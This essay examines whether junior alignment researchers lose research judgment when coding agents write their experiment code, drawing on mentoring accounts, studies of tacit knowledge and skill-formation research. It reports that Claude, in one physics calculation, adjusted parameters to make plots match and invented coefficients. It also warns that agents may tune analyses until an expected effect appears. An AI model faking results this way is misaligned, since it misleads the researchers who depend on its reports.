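# Whether junior alignment researchers lose research judgment when AI does their coding

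## The argument that delegation costs juniors their judgment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of their work is experimental. They train or prompt a language model, measure how it behaves and try to explain the result. People entering the field now hand much of the programming for these experiments to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Some researchers fear that people who skip this programming will not learn to tell a sound experiment from a broken one, and will later be unable to check the work of AI systems. The fear is mostly about junior researchers, those in roughly their first two years of research.

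Suppose a fellow in a training program wants to know whether training a small language model on flattering replies also makes it agree with users' factual mistakes. The fellow describes the experiment to an agent in a paragraph and leaves it to work. The agent writes the code, rents a processor, trains the model, scores its answers and returns a chart with a short report. The chart shows the trained model agreeing with mistakes much more often than the original, as the fellow expected, so the fellow starts planning the next experiment.

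The same work might have taken the fellow a week by hand. The fellow might have noticed while reading the training data that one reply in ten stops mid-sentence. Two training runs might have crashed, and the settings that fixed them might have made the comparison with the original model unfair. The fellow might have found, while looking for an unrelated bug, that the scoring script counts every answer beginning with "Yes" as agreement, even "Yes, many people think so, but they are wrong". A fault like that could produce the whole chart. The agent may have run into the same problems and handled them well or badly, but the fellow has seen only the chart and has learned nothing from them either way.

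Here, implementation means writing, running and debugging an experiment's code and inspecting its data. Delegation means giving a task to an AI and taking its result, with or without checking. The flattery experiment is invented, but people do work this way. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, one researcher's account of working with the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar good day, in which an agent runs the experiment from start to finish on a rented processor while the researcher does something else and comes back to read the report. The researcher advises quickly checking exploratory work for major errors, and verifying it fully only once later work depends on the result. That is reasonable advice for someone who can recognize a major error, which a beginner may not be able to do.

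### Fellow, mentor and agent

Many newcomers pass through an alignment training program, a course or fellowship in which they do research under a mentor. One is MATS, a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London. According to its applicants' page, *Autumn 2026*, the main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who tracks progress and helps clear obstacles. Over 12 weeks, a fellow working 480 hours is guaranteed 12 hours of a mentor's time, though some mentors give two or three times as much. MATS counts more than 500 researchers and over 100 mentors since late 2021.

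Mentors and fellows divide decisions in different ways. In one stream, mentors assign a project's direction and leave the tactics to the fellow; in another, the fellow may choose almost any project within a theme. One biosecurity mentor warns applicants, "I will not debug code." Broadly, the mentor sets or approves a direction and comments on results, and the fellow decides which experiments to run. Fellows used to implement those experiments too. AI agents now do much of that work, and because mentors were seldom present for it, they may see little difference from week to week.

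### Research taste and tacit knowledge

Research taste is what researchers call the judgment that guides open decisions, from choosing a problem to doubting a result. It would lead an experienced person to look twice at the flattery chart, perhaps before being able to say why. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Smith (2003), in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, traces the idea's best-known formula, "we can know more than we can tell", to his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

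Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started with the cyclist, who stays upright without being able to explain how and may even have a false theory of it. He argued that people attend to a whole while relying on particulars they do not attend to. Someone who recognizes a friend, for example, attends to the face while relying on details of the eyes and mouth that they usually cannot list. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but when asked which syllables signaled it, they named the wrong ones.

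Intellectual skills have the same structure on this account. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. People learn to identify species only by practising under a teacher, and becoming an expert on insects takes many years. Teachers can give examples and instructions, but pupils must discover through their own effort something the teacher could not say. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi says that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up even rules that the master does not know.

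If Polanyi was right, a mentor cannot teach research taste through explanation alone, and a junior researcher also needs some kind of practice, though the theory does not specify which kind. Medical students practise diagnosis at the bedside without having to build their own stethoscopes. Similarly, a fellow who interprets many results under a mentor's supervision may be practising the skill that matters even though an agent wrote all the code.

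### The four steps

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), Minas Karamanis gives one of the fullest statements of this fear, writing about astrophysics. The essay follows two imaginary doctoral students, Alice and Bob, through projects that would take their supervisor a month or two and should take a student a year. Alice gets stuck on coordinate systems, writes a plotting script that produces garbage, and works through these problems herself. Bob has an agent summarize the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each publishes one correct, unremarkable paper, and the supervisor cannot tell their weekly reports apart. At the end of the year, only Alice can look at a plot and know that its normalization is wrong.

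For alignment research the argument has four steps.

1. Researchers learn taste partly through implementation.
2. Delegation removes that part of the learning.
3. Nothing else in a junior researcher's training replaces it.
4. Overseeing AI later will require the missing judgment.

Oversight here means checking an AI's work and behavior well enough to catch errors and to stop or correct it.

Support for the claim that implementation teaches taste comes mostly from experienced people looking back. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Earning taste and judgment* (2026), credits almost all of his taste to writing routine code and fixing bugs thousands of times. Karamanis adds that nobody can separate the instructive parts of this work from the tedious parts in advance, because a researcher may discover only years later which debugging sessions taught them something. This matters because people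 who could identify the instructive hours could delegate the rest without losing any of the training. These recollections are weak evidence, however, because people who trained in only one way can't easily judge whether another way would have worked.

How much learning a junior loses by delegating depends on what they delegate. Karamanis accepts asking a model for a plotting command but objects when the model chooses the method or decides what the data mean. *Outrunning your headlights*, a post by someone who works in bioinformatics, describes a different loss. Building an analysis used to take so much effort that people first asked whether it made sense and whether the tool fitted the question. An agent will now suggest an unfamiliar statistical technique and run it at a keystroke, and after several rounds the user can no longer tell whether a result is good news. This user has lost forethought,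 whereas Bob missed the experience of failing, so the remedies differ. The post suggests forming a strong opinion about the result before the agent starts, and expecting that opinion to be wrong, which a fellow can do without writing any code.

Writers on the subject offer the least support for the claim that nothing else replaces the lost learning. Karamanis compares delegation to reading the solutions to physics exercises, which feels like understanding until the exam. The comparison is an argument against passive reading, but more active substitutes exist. Osmani thinks that juniors must now acquire taste "on purpose", and so assumes that they can.

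*What We Lose When Coding Becomes Reviewing* (pickles.news, 2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that overusing AI may erode. Karamanis's example is the physicist Matthew Schwartz, who supervised Claude through a calculation in theoretical physics and had a publishable paper in two weeks instead of a year. Claude's first draft, ready in three days, looked professional but was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. Schwartz noticed, which Karamanis attributes to his decades of doing similar calculations by hand. The episode is good evidence that an expert could catch errors a novice might have missed. It is weaker evidence that the expertise came from working by hand, since no physicist who had learned the subject another way tried the same task.

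The conclusion needs all four steps, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Perhaps researchers get their taste from papers and arguments with colleagues, in which case juniors who delegate lose some programming ability and little else. Perhaps implementation does teach taste, but fellows who delegate still read the data and chase odd results, and so keep most of the benefit. The loss might be real, but a program could fix it by providing the missing practice another way. Or future oversight might require different abilities from running experiments, so that juniors would do worse research without being worse overseers. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole argument about 41 percent. Each step could also be partly true. For example, delegation could remove a third of the learning, and mentors could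 restore half of that.

### Skill formation and skill loss

Discussions of AI and expertise often confuse two harms. One is a failure of skill formation, in which a person never acquires a skill. The other is skill loss, or deskilling, in which a skill the person already had declines. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports examples of each. After experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the inside of the body with flexible probes, began using AI on some days, they found precancerous growths less often on days without it. Their skill seems to have declined. Software engineers who did a coding task with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz about the task than engineers who did it without one. The quiz tested what they had just learned, so the lower scores reflect a failure of skill formation. The information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people in this position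 as "borrowing skills from the AI".

To show that people lose a skill, a study has to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it. To show that newcomers fail to develop the skill, it has to compare those who learned with AI against similar newcomers who learned without it, testing both groups without AI. Evidence of one harm does not establish the other. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher whom Lenharo interviewed, found that accountants had forgotten several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. Rinta-Kahila also expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding. That may well be true, but the accountants had learned their work before the software took it over, so their forgetting is weak evidence about people who never learn it.

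The main concern with junior alignment researchers is that they may never develop research judgment in the first place. MATS invites technical researchers with no background in machine learning to apply for its Winter 2027 cohort, and a fellow without that background has no skill at running machine learning experiments to lose. Most members of Karamanis's own research group, by contrast, use agents regularly but learned to do the work first, and on Karamanis's account they can explain every modeling choice. A failure to develop judgment is also harder to notice than a loss of it, because people like Bob have no earlier performance to compare with the present one, and so their records contain no decline.

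### Opposing views

Three replies recur, and they deny different steps.

- Faster work gives more experience: a junior who delegates the code can run many more experiments, and so has more chances to choose, predict and be surprised.
- Mentors can teach taste directly, by explaining their own decisions and correcting those of the junior.
- The skill may soon be unnecessary, because AI systems will do the research and perhaps the checking too.

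Sam Dower argues for speed in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026), written for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Dower agrees that taste matters most and grows only through many iterations, and concludes that someone with 30 hours for a project should leave all the coding to AI. Dower reasons that people learn faster when the feedback loop, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right, is shorter. But a shorter loop helps only if the feedback is true. To check the code, Dower advises asking the model that wrote it for a summary and questioning it until one is confident. In the flattery experiment, the fellow would have to think to ask how the script treats an answer that begins with "Yes".

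If juniors could learn judgment through direct teaching, the third step would be false. Polanyi's theory limits direct teaching but doesn't rule it out, since the pupils in his examples practise under a teacher. Direct teaching also takes time, and a mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week has little time for it.

One objection to the fourth step is that the skill will soon be unnecessary. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, copies of Claude proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments, analyzed the results and shared findings with one another. Karamanis replies to people who say "just wait" that better models can handle a wider range of problems under supervision but still need a supervisor. Anthropic's agents do not refute that reply, because they could send each idea to a server that returned a score. The flattery experiment has no such server, so a person or another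 AI must judge whether the chart measures flattery at all.

Argument alone will not settle any of these disputes. The cases below test the four steps against what happened when people in research mentoring, laboratories, medicine, flying and programming learned or worked with less practice of their own.

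## How alignment mentors say research taste is learned

Alignment mentors have written at length about how newcomers learn to judge research well. Their accounts are relevant to delegating coding to AI because they describe which experiences train which kinds of judgment, though few of the mentors were writing mainly about coding agents.

Alignment mentors don't all mean the same thing by research taste. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), means roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Research Taste*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, uses the term more broadly, to include noticing when a result looks odd. A fellow who chose an excellent problem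 but missed the fault in the flattery experiment's scoring script could have good taste in Olah's sense while lacking part of what Nanda means.

### Intuition trained on examples

In 2025 Nanda described research taste as a combination of four things. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how models and methods work, which lets a researcher explain a gut feeling and sometimes overrule it. The strategic picture covers which questions in the field matter, what people have tried and what would count as a contribution. Conviction is the confidence to continue through setbacks. Nanda warns that people usually become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are accurate, and finds that juniors often benefit from seeing an exciting idea of their own fail.

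On this account, people can learn the framework and the strategic picture fairly directly, by reading and talking to experts, but intuition is harder to learn. Nanda compares it to a neural network, whose predictions are poor at first and improve with training on many varied examples. For a researcher, an example is a decision and its outcome. Researchers get few of these, so Nanda looks for ways to get more and to learn more from each one.

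Mentors are the best source of extra examples. A junior who asks a mentor whether to run experiment A or B gets an answer at once, or at least an experienced person's guess, while a junior working alone has to run something and wait. Asking a mentor is like supervised learning, in which a model receives the right answer to each example, while working alone is like reinforcement learning, in which it acts and then learns from a reward that may come much later. Published papers also provide examples, but they are a biased sample because failed ideas seldom get published.

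How fast people learn each part of taste depends, for Nanda, on the length of its feedback loop.

| Time until feedback | What the researcher is learning to do |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Write, run and debug experiment code; interpret a single result |
| Days | Understand the field's concepts; explore without getting stuck; write up results |
| Weeks | Choose the next experiment; decide when to change direction; recognize a bad idea without trying it |
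| Months | Come up with good research ideas |

Nanda adds that some skills in the fastest group are still slow to learn. A crash gives immediate feedback, but a subtle bug may give none. For example, the code might split text into slightly different pieces from those the model saw in training, which lowers the model's performance a little without an error message. Noticing that a result does not support the claim based on it is also slow to learn. Spotting the fault in the flattery experiment is one of these slow skills, even though the fault is in a few lines of code.

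Nanda advises beginners to start with the skills that give quick feedback and to rely on other people's judgment for the slower ones, for instance by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper. Practice at running and interpreting experiments then gives them a better base for learning taste. This advice supports the claim that implementation teaches taste. It also makes delegation look risky, because agents now do most of the work that gives the quickest feedback. But Nanda recommends language models for much research code and does not conclude that beginners should code by hand.

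Nanda bases this account on supervising more than 20 papers. That experience is good evidence of which skills juniors find hard, but weaker evidence that they must learn the skills in this order, because Nanda had no comparison group that learned them in a different one. The neural network is an analogy, and a person may learn more from one good explanation of a bug than a network would from a hundred examples.

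### Why judgment about ideas develops slowly

Olah says taste in problems is hard to train because researchers usually have to carry out an idea to find out whether it is good. This often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah's exercises replace this feedback with larger amounts of less reliable feedback, such as a mentor's ratings of a list of ideas.

Olah also warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any research. He argues that taste needs both theoretical knowledge and close familiarity with the research, and suggests helping with someone else's project or doing short projects alone. Olah wrote the piece in 2021, when gaining that familiarity was nearly the same thing as writing the code, and it is unclear whether directing an agent would give a newcomer the same familiarity.

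A former MATS fellow interviewed Nanda, Lauro Langosco and several other researchers about what a bright technical newcomer would not learn quickly. In an account published in 2024, the fellow names three skills: taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication. Taste takes longest to develop and, in the fellow's view, explains most of the gap between junior and senior researchers. When the fellow got stuck on mathematics for a master's thesis, a doctoral student would make more progress in an hour than the fellow had in several. A professor then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked. The professor knew more identities and methods, but the main difference seemed to be a better sense of which step to try next. Small advantages of this kind compound, so in a four-step proof, someone who picks the right move 80 percent of the time succeeds about three times as often as someone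 who picks it 60 percent of the time.

Suspicion seemed easier to learn. Interviewees said that juniors sometimes read too much into their evidence, but also that many people learn to doubt a result after just one round of peer review, and that some do so from the start. The interviewer kept suspicion on the list anyway, because people tend to favor evidence for what they already believe and because research requires more doubt than most newcomers expect. If the interviewees are right, critics can teach juniors part of what they need to catch the flattery fault, without any debugging. Doubt would make the fellow open the scoring script, but recognizing what is wrong with it might still depend on having written a few such scripts.

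The interviews also suggest that mentors matter so much because they give feedback quickly. The interviewer estimates that a large machine learning experiment might take a month to set up and run, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which is roughly 7,000 times faster per idea. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, but mentoring should be most useful where experiments are slowest.

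Mentors also disagree about how to choose problems. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that some projects begin with a day of quick experiments on whatever looks interesting, followed by a short document that colleagues comment on. A reader replied that this method produces mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez attributed part of the disagreement to different views on whether alignment research has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out. Olah quoted researchers who distrust advice, including Christian Szegedy, who traced most of his research errors to heeding the criticisms of respected mentors. Olah saw truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

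A junior who learns from one mentor's answers therefore learns that mentor's taste, including any mistakes. Agreement among the accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda was one of the interviewees, and the interviewer recommends Olah's exercises, so the three accounts are closer to one school of thought than to three independent sources.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

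People are not always right to trust what they have learned from experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and acted on it, often successfully.

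They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. People can acquire such a skill only if two conditions hold.

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

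Fires and sick infants meet the first condition, since there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse. Share prices do not, because traders would already have acted on any public sign that predicted them. Long experience in a field without such signs produces confidence without skill. Kahneman experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and was sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure of them.

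The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when their feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, so he infected the patients himself and made his hunches look correct.

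Kahneman and Klein describe a case that bears on whether other training can replace experience. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They confirmed the findings at another hospital and wrote a training program for new nurses. So it is sometimes possible to draw out an expert's tacit knowledge and teach it, which one wouldn't expect from a strict reading of Polanyi. Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether the new nurses became as good as the experienced ones. They also count indirect experience as practice. A fire commander has fought many fires and probably imagined many more, over years of thinking and talking about them.

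### Which parts of taste meet the conditions

Debugging a program that crashes easily meets both conditions. The same causes produce the same errors, and a fix works or fails within minutes. Errors that do not crash the program may meet only one. Scoring scripts go wrong in a limited number of ways, so valid cues exist, but a researcher who never discovers the error gets no feedback, or gets false feedback from a chart that looks good.

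Choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem can also meet these conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. The researcher, either a human expert or an AI model, described experiments in words and read reports from a fixed coding agent that ran them, but never saw the code. The 24 experts worked on eight machine learning problems, with at least two experts per problem and 40 hours of processor time per attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because every model used the same coding agent, differences between models came from how they chose and interpreted experiments. The problems were evidently regular enough for skill to improve results.

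The experts' results also show that people can exercise this judgment without touching the code, but the experts all had research experience related to their problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tested no beginners, so the results don't show whether people can acquire the judgment that way. The experts also had unusually good feedback. The problems were easy to verify, a script scored each submission, one AI monitor reviewed the coder's reports, and an auditing agent looked for scores obtained by breaking the rules. A fellow with an ordinary coding agent has none of this unless someone sets it up.

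Judging an idea before anyone has tried it is much harder. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better on a set of tests. They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and showed each of 45 difficult pairs to five of them. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), about the same as chance. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, identified afterwards, raised the figure to just 60 percent. The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

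A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the 45 right, or 64.4 percent. Its seven-pair lead over the experts could partly be luck, but it also scored 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where the same model without that training did no better than chance. Descriptions of ideas therefore contain valid cues that the experts had not picked up. Their environment was regular enough to learn from, but they had probably never had anything like 6,000 examples with clear outcomes. The test was somewhat artificial, because each judgment took about nine minutes and the experts could not try anything out. It still suggests that years in a field do not by themselves teach people to predict which ideas will work.

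Choosing a research problem offers the worst conditions for learning. The few pieces of feedback a year that Olah describes are slow and unclear, since an important question can lead nowhere and a dull one can produce a popular paper. Experienced people also disagree about what success would look like, as the dispute over Perez's method shows.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some tasks but not at others that seem closely related. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. Research taste probably divides in the same way, which complicates the argument about delegation. Agents take over or summarize the parts that are easiest to learn from experience, such as debugging and reading a single result. The parts juniors would keep are hard to learn from experience, with or without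 an agent.

### What the account implies for delegation

If slow feedback holds juniors back, coding agents should help. An idea that took a week to test may take an afternoon, and the few pieces of feedback a year that Olah describes could become dozens. Perez encourages collaborators to run "tons of experiments" when they are quick and informative, though he adds that juniors who just follow interesting results need a mentor to set or check the direction. BlueDot Impact, which argues for leaving all the code to AI, adds that juniors who spend less time coding have more time to write up and share their work, and that much of the best feedback comes from doing so.

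However, agents shorten only the coding part of the loop. A three-day training run still takes three days when an agent writes the script. Agents also won't shorten the time other researchers need to judge whether a question was worth asking.

Juniors may also learn less from each experiment when agents write the code. Nanda says that an example contains much more than success or failure, and advises juniors to ask afterwards whether an outcome came from luck, execution or their own judgment. A fellow who wrote the code can usually make a fair guess, but one who delegated it has only a chart and a summary, and cannot easily tell whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a bad implementation. The fellow may then drop a good idea because of a bug, and learn to distrust similar ideas.

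Mistakes in the other direction may be worse. People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, so errors that agree with a fellow's hunch are the most likely to go unnoticed. An agent may keep adjusting an analysis until the expected effect appears, as Claude did with Matthew Schwartz's plots. Like the typhoid physician, the fellow then sees every hunch confirmed and grows more confident.

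### The argument from volume

The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the case for speed most clearly in *How does AI impact skill formation?* (2026), a comment on a trial in which programmers who used AI learned less from a task. He accepts this finding but points out that AI users may also complete more tasks. If they learn 75 percent as much from each task, they learn more overall when they complete more than a third more tasks. Goedecke says he does not know whether this happens in practice, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

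In this argument, total learning equals the number of experiments times the learning from each. In an example with invented numbers, a fellow has ten weeks, or 50 working days. If each experiment takes five days, three of them spent coding by hand, the fellow completes 10. If an agent removes the three days of coding, each experiment takes two days and the fellow completes 25.

If a fellow learns one unit from each experiment done by hand, 10 such experiments yield 10 units. Delegating 25 experiments yields more only if the fellow learns over 40 percent (10/25) as much from each one. A fellow who learns half as much from each delegated experiment finishes with 12.5 units, and one who learns 30 percent as much finishes with 7.5.

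Suppose a fifth of the delegated results are wrong and nobody notices. If the fellow learns nothing from the five wrong results, only 20 experiments count, and the break-even share rises to 10/20, or 50 percent. But someone who believes a wrong result usually learns something false from it. If each wrong result cancels a correct lesson, the 20 good results are worth only 15, and the break-even share is 10/15, or about 67 percent. If three results in ten are wrong and each still cancels a correct lesson, the share reaches 100 percent, so the fellow would have to learn as much from each delegated experiment as from one done by hand.

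This comparison is unfair to agents in one respect, because it assumes that a beginner's own code is always right. If a fifth of the handmade experiments also had unnoticed faults, both sides would shrink by the same proportion and the break-even share would return to 40 percent. The comparison therefore depends on whether delegation increases the rate of unnoticed errors. A good agent may well make fewer mistakes than a beginner, but a beginner who has spent three days with the code has had more chances to find its mistakes.

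A single total can also hide a skill the fellow hardly practises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each delegated experiment teaches 80 percent as much as a hand-coded one about choosing experiments, 60 percent as much about interpreting results and 5 percent as much about debugging. In the last column of the table, each of the five wrong results cancels a correct lesson.

| Units of learning | 10 by hand | 25 delegated, all correct | 25 delegated, 5 wrong |
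|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Debugging | 10 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | 30 | 36.25 | 21.75 |

When every result is correct, the delegating fellow learns more in total but gets only an eighth as much debugging practice. That may be sensible if agents will always do the debugging. But if debugging is how people learn to suspect a scoring script, the fellow will miss more wrong results, move from the third column toward the fourth, and fall behind in interpretation as well.

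The multiplication leaves out the mentor's time, which does not increase when the fellow works faster. A mentor who gives one hour a week for ten weeks can spend an hour on each of 10 experiments but only 24 minutes on each of 25. If Nanda is right that a mentor's answers are the best examples a junior gets, this is another reason the fellow learns less from each experiment, whoever writes the code.

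If the fellow spends an extra day on each delegated experiment reading the code and data, and catches and fixes every error, each experiment takes three days. The fellow then completes about 17 experiments, and the break-even share is 60 percent. That is worse than the 50 percent for wrong results that teach nothing, but better than the 67 percent for wrong results that mislead. The checking would also restore some of the detail that delegation removed, so the fellow would probably learn more from each experiment than before.

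## How laboratory skill passes between scientists

The mentors' accounts rely on memory, but two studies gathered evidence from scientists while they were still learning. In one, a sociologist traced how laboratories learned to build a new laser. In the other, education researchers scored the work of biology doctoral students every year for four years. Neither study involved AI, but both help show whether scientists learn from doing the work, from contact with skilled people, or from both. A coding agent can remove both ways of learning, because it does the work and solves the problems that would have sent a junior to a colleague for help.

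### Building the TEA laser

In 1970, Harry Collins was looking for a topic for a master's thesis in sociology. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wandered around the laboratories at the University of Essex and ended up writing about a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. It runs on carbon dioxide at much higher pressure than earlier gas lasers, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defense laboratory solved this problem in 1968 but kept the laser secret until 1970. The parts were fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

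In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building one. He interviewed their members and, later, those of five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. The laser suited this kind of study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had built one that worked.

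Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, some with internal reports as well as articles. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, four of which involved someone moving for a longer period. Even so, teams often came back from a visit, built a laser that failed, and had to ask again. One British group, which had entered the field later, built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work or explain the failure, and gave up.

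Every laboratory that taught others to build the laser had already built a working one. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. He concluded that the knowledge could not be separated from the person who had gained it through practice.

Some of the gaps in the written instructions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article gives enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists likewise answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor had to know what to ask.

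Other gaps existed because the builders did not know what mattered. A Canadian scientist learned only from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Lasers also worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

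Someone who knows that a banister rail will do knows what can safely be ignored. Similar knowledge helps with the flattery experiment, which might have fifty settings, few of which could reverse its conclusion. Someone who has run many similar experiments would probably look at the scoring rule early.

### Tacit or merely unwritten

Collins inferred that all scientific knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible to state even in principle, and that learning it is more like learning a language than receiving information. His evidence does not fully support this, because scientists could have published their secrets and the tip about the banister rail can be written in one sentence. He also described a later article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but its members had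 first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and had changed the electrode material as a result. Collins accepted, too, that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

Collins (2001) allowed for this objection in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. He defined tacit knowledge to include things that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulas or diagrams, and listed five kinds of it.

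- Concealed knowledge: experts keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no space for it.
- Mismatched salience: expert and learner attend to different variables, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: people can point to something or demonstrate it, but a description does not convey it.
- Unrecognized knowledge: experts do something important without noticing, and learners pick up the habit by working beside them.
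- Uncognized knowledge: people can do something, such as form a sentence in their native language, without knowing how they do it.

Ostensive knowledge resists description, but an expert can show it to a learner on purpose. People can pass on the last kind only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and Collins found no example of it in the case he studied. The other kinds are easier to write down. Experts could publish what they conceal, and can explain a mismatch once they notice it. Unrecognized knowledge often becomes explicit as a science matures. According to the blog Commoncog's summary of Collins's later work, much tacit knowledge could be made explicit "with enough time and effort", but researchers often need weeks or months to extract it from practitioners. The training program for neonatal nurses shows that this effort can succeed.

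Written instructions may still not be enough. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement until 1999, when a team in Glasgow managed it during a second visit from a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov. The Moscow group's book had mentioned that the supporting thread needed a fatty film, such as pork fat, where it touched the crystal, but nobody could put the right amount into words. The book also had a diagram of the crystal hanging from a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a simplified drawing.

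The leader of the Glasgow team said that they mostly learned patience from Checkhov, their visitor. Before, if several runs in a morning gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing such a result. Collins suggested that papers should report how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still takes. A coding agent could easily keep such a record, and a fellow who read it would see how much persistence a result can require, which the Glasgow team had needed Checkhov to show them.

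These cases apply only partly to alignment research. Code is much easier to copy than a laser, and a fellow can download all the code for a published experiment and run it without calling anyone. But running the code doesn't show the fellow which choices in it matter, so mismatched salience remains a problem.

### Biology students and their postdocs

Collins studied experienced physicists learning one device. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) studied the early years of research training in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*. They recruited 336 students who began biology doctorates at 53 American universities in fall 2014 and analyzed data from 297 of them.

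Each year the students submitted something they had written without help, such as a draft article or a dissertation proposal. Two raters working blind scored it on twelve skills, using a scale from 0 to 3.25. The skills included forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls, analyzing data, basing conclusions on results and finding alternative explanations. These skills cover much of what Nanda means by research taste, but not choosing an important problem. The raters did not assess manual laboratory skills.

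About 35 percent of the students improved steadily over the four years. Another 13 percent declined and then recovered, and about half stayed level or declined slightly. To find what was associated with improvement, Feldon and colleagues asked students in their second year who in their laboratory took part in each of ten activities, from discussing ideas to collecting data. They also asked about relations with professors and fellow students. They tested 78 variables in all.

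Students who said that postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate and usually hold temporary posts) joined in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of steady improvement (95 percent interval 1.59 to 11.10). They also had 5.14 times the odds of a favorable move between skill groups from the third year to the fourth. The corresponding figure for senior students' participation in discussions was 4.5. Neither the mere presence of postdocs in the laboratory nor anything lead professors did, in the laboratory or as mentors, was a significant predictor.

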